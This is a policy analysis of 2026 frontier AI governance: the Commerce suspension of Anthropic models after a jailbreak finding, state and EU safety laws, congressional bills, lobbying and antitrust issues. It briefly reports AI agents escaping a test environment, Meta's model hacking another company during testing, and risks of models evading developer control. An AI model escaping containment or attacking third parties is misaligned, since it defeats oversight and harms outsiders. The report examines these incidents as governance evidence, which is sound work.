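Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and the company then worked with Anthropic to review the evidence. Amazon later joined Microsoft, Google and others in drafting the shared scale for jailbreaks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred people had signed the open letter asking Commerce to lift the order, including executives from Google, which competes with Anthropic. Reuters had earlier counted over 80 signatures. The signatories argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". They were acting partly in their own interest, since many security teams were using the models and any developer's next release might face the same treatment.

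OpenAI avoided a public fight in both disputes. It signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In June, OpenAI accepted the request to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, although Altman called this "bad news" and said the process wasn't quite optimal. The center thinks OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic.

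### The powers used and the limits proposed

Anthropic published its framework for a federal law on June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter. The order was nearly the opposite of what the framework recommended.

| Limit that Anthropic suggested | What Commerce did |
|---|---|
| Act only on one of four listed violations | Cited a risk of foreign military-intelligence use |
| Go to court for each remedy | Imposed the license requirement at once, without a court |
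| Treat equally capable models alike | Named two models from one developer |
| Let the developer appeal quickly to a judge | Negotiated with the company in private |
| Let an emergency order lapse unless a court upholds it | Kept the order in force until Commerce chose to change it |

On the day of the order, Anthropic said it still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

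Anthropic's requests didn't create the power that Commerce used, though critics are right that the company had argued for years that some models belong under export control. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law and existing regulations. OpenAI had opposed any power to block releases, and it still came under pressure two weeks later. A developer that had never asked for regulation would have been just as exposed. A new law with careful limits wouldn't by itself remove the older powers, so Congress would have to decide whether the new process replaces them.

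The case also shows a gap in Anthropic's framework. The fourth violation it lists would let an agency act when the developer or its chosen evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Amazon's researchers were neither, and Anthropic considered their finding minor. If outsiders discovered a dangerous jailbreak and the developer disputed it, the agency might have no grounds to act except through the temporary emergency order, which the framework offers only as an option. Counting the findings of government testers as well would fix this.

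### Was an emergency power needed?

Supporters of the order have a good argument that speed matters, because a jailbreak can spread online within hours and a regulation takes months to write. Even the Center for American Progress, which calls the current arrangement a de facto licensing system, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure and court review. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, also thinks a legitimate security concern may be behind the order, and rejects some European politicians' view that it was a "kill switch" aimed at Europe.

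The need for speed doesn't justify every part of the order, however. An official could act within a day and still give reasons, set an end date and restrict only the dangerous function. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, written by a supporter of AI oversight, objects that the administration chose "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". The broad order also had drawbacks for security, because defenders lost the same tools as attackers.

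CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to turn to other countries' technology, even if it is worse. Nvidia makes the same argument about chips, and Anthropic has long rejected it in that case. The argument may be stronger for models, since a company can switch to another model far more easily than a country can build a chip industry. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that unpredictable policy is a problem for investors.

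Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging such risks and the lack of proportionate remedies. A proportionate remedy was probably available in June. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic can pass it to an older, weaker model. Commerce could have asked the company to do that with every request involving security flaws until the new classifier was ready. Defenders would still have lost Fable 5 for that work, but lawyers, scientists and most other customers could have kept using it.

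## How much of what developers asked for has become law or binding commitment?

Congress has not created a standard process for judging dangerous models, and no federal statute requires a developer to have such a model tested. The binding safety rules for frontier developers come from a few American states and the European Union, and mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and follow them. Government testing before release still depends on voluntary agreements.

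### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest requirements apply to those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue. Such a company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased model weights. It must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

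SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable but doesn't set a minimum level of safety. If a developer's framework promised defenses against industrial spies but its researchers kept weights on their laptops, the attorney general could take the company to court. A developer that had promised only basic defenses could legally provide nothing more. That gives companies a reason to promise less, although the frameworks are public and a weak one is easy to spot when compared with a rival's.

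New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that RAISE lacks the whistleblower protections found in most such laws.

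Illinois acted most recently of the three states. A CSIS study that runs to June 2026 listed its SB 315 as recently approved, and by mid-July OpenAI was treating it as part of an emerging national baseline. SB 315 requires outside audits, unlike the California and New York laws. California lawmakers added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York's proposed requirement met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed text. Developers in both states need only disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

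An audit may still fall well short of the evaluations Anthropic proposed. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) describes the Illinois requirement as "independent verification of key disclosures". An auditor with that task can check that a company ran the tests it described, but may never get the access to the model that evaluators would have under Anthropic's proposal.

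Most leading developers have come to accept these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI instead asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European rules as complying with California's. Both companies welcomed New York's law, and Lehane praised all three laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta had fought SB 1047, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. The bills that became law stayed close to what the leading companies were already doing, which probably explains much of the support.

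Eight of the nine texts in the CSIS comparison, including all the state bills, cover security against theft. The exception is a transparency proposal that Anthropic published in the summer of 2025. The omission was odd, because Anthropic had sent the White House eight requests on security in March 2025. Its June 2026 framework does cover security against theft.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company can show that it complies by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which has a chapter on safety and security, but the Act is binding whether or not the company signs the code.

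Under that chapter, a developer evaluates its own models and also brings in independent evaluators. It can skip the independent evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. The developer must also state which attackers its defenses are meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups other than states. This requirement is close to the third of RAND's five security levels, so the code comes nearer than any American law to the specific standard that both OpenAI and Anthropic left out of their June 2026 proposals.

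Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It therefore has to show compliance another way.

The European rules cover more than the American ones. None of the three imaginary developers used earlier to test Anthropic's proposed threshold would come under SB 53, since even Alder's model took only 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Alder and Birch would exceed the European threshold. Cedar, the large business with a cheap model, wouldn't, but European regulators can designate a smaller model that they consider a systemic risk. CSIS adds that the EU also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation, which the American bills leave out.

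The penalties differ even more. EU fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission's power to impose these fines was due to begin only in August 2026, so it is still largely untested.

### What is before Congress

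Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its most disputed clause would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, calls the seven weeks from draft to bill fast for Congress.

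The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains how the July version of the bill would work. A Commerce Department official would license independent verification organizations, and the largest developers would have to use them. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model, and the largest would also report catastrophic risks from models used only inside the company. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general could opt in to help enforce the law.

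Trahan released a summary of a revised version on November 19, without Obernolte as a formal partner. A discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in the House and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act followed within about two weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The table adds two older Senate bills, Mark Warner's and one that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Hashim and colleagues don't discuss weight security, and King & Spalding's account of Warner's bill doesn't mention state law, so those cells have dashes.

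| Bill | Who tests | Can the government block a release? | Weight security | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Yes, if a model is dangerous | – | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Yes, by order of the Commerce Secretary | – | Stronger state laws survive |
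| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | – | Stronger state laws survive |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | NSA, with 21 days' access | No | Developers give the NSA a copy of the weights | – |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part in testing | Developers hand over weights on request | No preemption clause |

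The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the government-run testing that OpenAI wants, but it includes the power to block that OpenAI opposed in June. Evaluators would examine models before internal use and before release. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people in charge of AI research. OpenAI's blueprint only asked assessors to track whether AI was speeding up its own development, while the bill would let the government stop a company from fully automating that work.

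Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties, as when Meta's model hacked another company during testing. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but object that most of its duties would begin 18 months after it passed, which would be December 2028 if it became law in June 2027. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, so for a year and a half the government might have the power to stop models but not the new system for testing them.

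The MONITOR Act would set up a true licensing system. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A formal system could be slower for developers, but they would know which approval they needed. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on private evaluators, as Anthropic's June framework did. It has no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on how strictly the evaluators judged each company's own plan.

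Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification. This would cover a cheap, distilled model like Cedar's, which compute thresholds miss. But developers would have to give the NSA the weights, configuration files and software needed to run each model, according to King & Spalding. With its own copy, the agency could remove the safeguards and test the model on secret computers. It would also hold the weights of every leading American model, which would make it an even more attractive target for foreign spies. Testing on the developer's own servers would avoid the extra copies, though it wouldn't work for test questions that company staff aren't allowed to see.

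Warner's bill would set a minimum fine of $100,000 for each day a model stays on the market without the required NSA access. Alder's AI revenue is $2 billion a year, or about $5.5 million a day, so the minimum fine would be less than 2% of that. The Attorney General could seek more, but would first have to give the company seven days to comply.

None of these bills is likely to pass in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a committee approved Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law in June. Even that modest measure, which OpenAI and many others support, has not become law. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senate bills from Hawley and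 others had no timetable for a vote.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which should help, since Democrats wrote or co-wrote all five bills. But Trump could veto any of them, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. The support of Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor, may therefore matter more than her single vote.

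### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

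The harm threshold is not unusual, since Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, to define catastrophic risk. The requirement that the risk be "imminent" matters more. If Alder's model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the work might still take months, and officials might not know of anyone attempting it. Alder's lawyers could then argue that the risk was serious but not imminent. The fullest version of Anthropic's June framework would have let an agency act on a "significant" risk, or when a developer had skipped its evaluations.

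Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second claim would be true if the new law replaced the powers the Commerce Department used in June, but it is less clear if the law left them in place. Anthropic replied that the draft represents the proposals in its framework, which did leave room for a lighter law. But Amodei had reportedly wanted an agency able to block releases from the first day, and it is hard to see how this draft would create one. After what happened to Fable 5, Anthropic also had an obvious reason to want tight limits on officials' powers.

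### Should a federal law replace state laws?

Federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. It can set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not, and the White House wants a ceiling. Its 2025 AI Action Plan told agencies to consider withholding AI funds from states with burdensome rules, and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace existing and future state laws. Trump can't do this by executive order alone, because only Congress can pass a new law that overrides California's.

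Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025 but dropped it. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it. Amodei called the ban "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The ban would probably have stopped California, New York and Illinois from enforcing any of the laws described above.

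The companies still disagree about what a federal law should do to the states:

- **OpenAI**, which sought relief from state laws in 2025, now encourages states to copy one another ("reverse federalism") until Congress adopts a single national standard.
- **Anthropic** would accept preemption only as part of a strong federal regime. Its October draft would displace some state laws.
- **Google** has asked for one federal framework on frontier models since March 2025.
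- **Nvidia's** chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in December 2025 that state-by-state regulation would bring the industry to a halt.

One of Lehane's two main arguments for a national standard is that differing laws take money and engineers away from safety work, particularly at small companies. This argument has some force for the future, since states have introduced hundreds of AI bills. But the three frontier laws are so alike that Lehane himself treats them as a common baseline. A developer could meet both New York's and California's usual reporting deadlines by filing everything within 72 hours, and most of the duties don't apply to small companies.

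Lehane also argues that states lack the classified information and technical staff to judge national security risks. That is a good reason for the federal government to run the tests, but not much of a reason to displace the existing state laws. California, New York and Illinois don't run tests. They require companies to disclose what they did, and a federal testing office could work alongside those requirements.

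The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the clause could reach all three frontier laws, though the draft borrowed much of their content. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. In July, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the clause so that it does not displace stronger state laws.

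Pressure from outside the industry may have contributed. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). Like the developers, these groups wanted a federal law. They asked for mandatory minimum federal standards and compulsory independent audits, and they opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker national ones.

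Illinois's experience offers some support for a federal floor rather than a ceiling. Its legislators adopted compulsory audits only after California and New York had failed to, and a federal ceiling modeled on those two states' laws would have blocked the audit requirement. If Congress does set a ceiling, an expiry date like the three-year one in the June draft would limit the harm from setting it badly.

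### The Paris Call

International commitments are weaker still. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The text has no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

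The phrase "where appropriate" lets each signatory decide when outside testing is needed. The shared alerts could be more useful, since a flaw found in one company's model often affects another's. But a system without Google, Meta or any Chinese developer would miss many important incidents. Google signed the European code and has an agreement with CAISI, so its absence doesn't show that it rejects testing. Meta has neither signed the code nor made such an agreement, although it joined the September accord at the White House.

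Earlier pledges had wider support. CSIS counts 20 companies that committed in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. About 16 months later, California, which was not a party to the pledge, made that practice a legal duty, so a voluntary pledge can lead to a law.

### Law, pledge or neither?

The table sorts the main requests by the legal force behind them in early December 2026.

| Request | In law | By voluntary pledge or agreement | Not met |
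|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | California and the EU; New York from January 2027 | The Seoul commitments elsewhere | A federal duty |
| Regular outside audits or evaluations | Illinois | The European code; six companies' promise to hire auditors by December 31 | A federal duty, or published reviews by every evaluator |
| Protection of model weights | Company plans in state law; security duties under the EU's AI Act | Companies' own policies | A federal security standard for frontier developers |
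| Government tests before release | None | CAISI's agreements and the June 2026 review | OpenAI's compulsory evaluation |
| A permanent CAISI | None | None | A House committee approved a bill, but Congress has not passed it |
| Power to block a release, with defined grounds and an appeal | None in federal law | None | Anthropic's proposal; older export powers remain |
| One federal framework in place of state laws | None | None | OpenAI's and Google's request |
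| Tighter limits on chips | Federal export rules, including the November 2026 rule | Nvidia's promise to check smaller cloud providers | Several measures still before Congress |

Of the three main requests, the federal government has turned only chip controls into binding rules, and those rules mostly bind chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers. BIS can loosen them on its own. State safety laws are harder to undo, because a legislature has to repeal them or Congress has to override them. But no state can give a developer access to the NSA's classified tests or give CAISI a budget.

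## Whose interests do the proposals serve?

Chip controls, the one main request that has become binding federal law, cost Nvidia a lot in sales and Anthropic very little. Critics think this is typical, and say frontier developers ask for rules that hurt competitors more than themselves and cite national security to make those rules hard to refuse. The general term is regulatory capture, in which rules meant to restrain an industry end up serving its biggest companies.

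A rule can be good for the public even if it also benefits the company that asked for it. But governments rely on developers for much of what they know about the risks, and a developer that works against what it publicly asks for deserves less trust.

### How each request could help the company making it

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI promised to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan, who reviewed the blueprint, replied that audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for any startup reaching the frontier. If they cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1% of AI revenue for Alder, the large imaginary developer from earlier, but a third of revenue for Birch, the small one with a strong model.

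Anthropic's thresholds mostly answer this charge, because Birch would owe nothing until it was a much bigger business, and by then $20 million would be a minor expense. OpenAI's blueprint has no numbers, so the protection is only a promise. In September Lehane repeated that the rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", but again gave no threshold. Thresholds would not address Khan's other worry, which is that an agency that keeps revising its own tests is always open to influence from the company that understands the technology best.

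Nvidia hinted at a similar charge about chips in 2025, when it answered Anthropic's stories of chip smuggling by saying that American firms should focus on innovation. Export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and remove rival bidders for scarce chips. OpenAI would gain in the same ways, yet Altman doubted that the controls would work. This difference suggests that Anthropic's position comes at least partly from its beliefs about AI.

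Open-weight developers have a reasonable complaint about release rules. A power to block releases would burden them more than other developers because they can't fix a model once it is public. Meta warned in 2025 against export controls on open models. But the added burden of release rules follows from the greater risk of releasing a model that can't be fixed, and Lehane wrote that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

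Describing AI as a national contest can also bring companies public money and softer regulation. Khan argues that OpenAI's focus on AI that improves itself moves the debate from consumer protection to national security, where the government takes on most of the responsibility and the leading companies become "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties". The blueprint's definition of safety leaves out privacy, fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. These are the subjects of most AI regulation and a continuing cost to companies that sell products. Khan calls the narrow definition defensible, because catastrophes are the worst risks, but also convenient.

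At least in Anthropic's case, a desire for government contracts does not explain the company's conduct well. Anthropic lost its standing with the Pentagon by insisting on limits to military use of its models, while OpenAI signed a contract for classified work.

### What the lobbying figures show

AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have quickly increased their spending from a low base. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* ("AI giants pour money into lobbying"), which cites the Financial Times.

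The table combines figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and from the campaign group Tech Oversight. Anthropic's second-quarter figure is the two companies' combined $3.17 million, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), minus OpenAI's spending. A dash means these sources give no figure.

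| Federal lobbying, millions of dollars | July–September 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Google (early 2026: its parent, Alphabet) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic | – | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | – | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia | – | 1.3 | – |

Lobbying spending rose again in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (Project On Government Oversight, 2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

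These totals are weak evidence of capture, because lobbyists have to disclose the subjects they worked on but not which side they took. Some of the increase was also defensive. Axios linked Anthropic's second-quarter spending to the June export controls on its models.

### Two networks of election money

Campaign spending shows more clearly which side the donors are on. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Citation Needed's spending tracker, *Leading the Future*, shows that the network's main committee raised $75.1 million. Nearly all of it came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and from OpenAI's president,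 Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million together.

The network's own figure is much higher. By April 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't fully check the claim.

The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that none of it goes toward influencing elections. The condition restricts Anthropic's own money, but a group with $40 million for policy work can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

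The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First about $15 million for him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). All groups on the safety side spent a total of $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI agenda.

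That race contradicts the common claim that all the money supports weaker rules. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, and treats them as one industry's attempt to buy favorable policy. Its concern about wealthy donors drowning out voters applies to both networks. But the combined total hides that the two networks want opposite policies and that some of the money can't be spent on elections.

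The spending has achieved little so far. AI super PACs put $79 million into 68 congressional races, but most Republicans whom either side backed in the closest contests lost. By October, OpenAI's Altman had said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman had told staff he had no plans for a second $25 million gift (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

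### Saying one thing and backing another

OpenAI has the most obvious conflict between its public position and the conduct of people close to it. On June 2, 2026, it presented the RAISE Act as a model for Congress. That same month, a network that its president, Brockman, had helped fund with his own money was trying to end the career of one of the act's authors. The company did not provide that money, but *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, quotes a report by the publication Transformer that Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, had input into creating the network. OpenAI told Transformer that Lehane is not involved in its legal strategy.

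Anthropic's public and private positions also conflict. The draft bill it privately showed lawmakers was weaker than the framework it had published in June. This is less serious than funding the other side, because the framework did allow for a lighter law.

The table applies the same two tests to the other large companies, using the positions described earlier. Amazon and SpaceXAI have too little on record to judge.

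| Company | Conduct that undercuts its public position | Support for a measure that could cost it money |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A private draft bill weaker than its public framework | Wants the government to be able to block its models, and repeated this the day it lost Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | Its president funded opponents of a law it praised | Opposes blanket protection from lawsuits |
| Google | Asked for a federal framework, while its lobbyists reportedly sought to ban state rules before one existed | Proposed that industry pay for its own regulator |
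| Microsoft | Praises outside testing, but reportedly lobbied for the same ban | Accepted the restrictions on China, where it could sell cloud services |
| Meta | Little: it openly prefers its own board to outside control | Agreed at the White House to hire an outside auditor |
| Nvidia | Lobbied against chip limits in September, then offered in November to support some | Promised stricter checks on smaller cloud customers |

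Some of the burdens in the last column are easier to accept than they look. Nvidia and Meta made their promises under political pressure. OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September, after all four had passed the legislature, so its support could not win any votes there. One of them, SB 1119, would still impose age checks, audits and parental controls on chatbots like ChatGPT. Another would burden companies that make DNA rather than OpenAI.

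Anthropic's position after Commerce shut down its models is the strongest evidence that a company means what it says. Anthropic had just learned what a government power to block releases could do to its business, and it still wanted the government to have that power, though with much tighter limits.

### When agreeing to be careful is illegal

Developers say competition makes them rush, so an obvious remedy would be an agreement among them to slow down. American antitrust law forbids rivals from unreasonably restricting competition among themselves. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices, and judge others by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

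The risk to competition depends on what the companies agree to do. If one company warns a competitor about a new jailbreak, customers of both are safer and competition hardly changes. A shared safety test is a little riskier, because the companies could design it to keep others out. An agreement that neither will release a stronger model before spring looks much like a deal to limit output, whatever the motive.

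On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate the talks or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favorably the same day. Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work.

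Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying users across the country. They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an agreement to develop AI more slowly, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

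The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to something. Four executives publicly praised the same idea, which hints at an agreement, but nobody had named a date, a model or a limit. Still, the suit shows why a company's lawyers might want written permission before a meeting about the pace of AI development.

Officials were suspicious of the industry's request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a "broad exemption" to allow a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than the waiver for conversations in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the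 AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse".

A slowdown would save the leading companies money, but by itself it would do little to protect them from competitors. An agreement to slow down binds only the companies that join, so a smaller rival could keep working and catch up. The leaders would be protected only if regulation also held back companies outside the agreement, which is why the combination of the two, which troubles Ferguson, deserves scrutiny.

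The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, gives antitrust experts' answers on whether such cooperation needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. For example, a company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department would challenge it. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

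Another paper cited a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court rejected that defense. A pact to slow AI could fail too, because its benefit is safety, and courts applying antitrust law's rule of reason count only benefits to competition.

Guidance should be enough for sharing warnings and test methods. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than people in the debate suggest. For a real slowdown, however, the safest legal route is a public rule that sets the pace for everyone, since companies that obey a law don't have to make a deal with each other. One of the Chamber's experts also preferred regulation, arguing that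 the developers' own incentives don't protect the public.

### Does talk of a race make the race worse?

Anthropic wrote that its first donation to Public First Action, in February 2026, was partly to ensure that "America leads the AI race". Yet Amodei had warned about such a race for years. If each country believes that the other will use AI to dominate it, neither wants to lose months to safety work, and each has a reason to distrust any offer to slow down together. The Chinese government could see exactly that threat in his argument that chip controls might give the United States a lasting lead. Talk of a race can also weaken rules at home, because opponents can claim that almost any restriction helps China.

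Amodei answers that an even contest would be the most dangerous kind, because neither side could risk stopping. A country that is ahead can use some of its lead to work on safety. Developers have occasionally given up time for safety. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, and OpenAI paused training in September after its agents escaped from a test environment for the second time.

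But a national lead doesn't automatically give any one company time to spare. The time a developer can give up without being overtaken is roughly

spare time = lead over the nearest rival that keeps going

American models lead Chinese ones by about seven months, but if Alder's closest American rival is one month behind and won't wait, Alder has only one month to spare. Chip controls could add several months to the lead over China, but Alder would still have only one month to spare. For American developers to use their lead over China, they would all have to slow down, either under a law or through the kind of agreement that the subscribers are suing over.

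If Chinese developers kept working at the same pace, a seven-month American pause would use up the whole US lead, and any further delay would need Beijing's cooperation. Years of describing AI as a race to beat China would make that cooperation harder to get.
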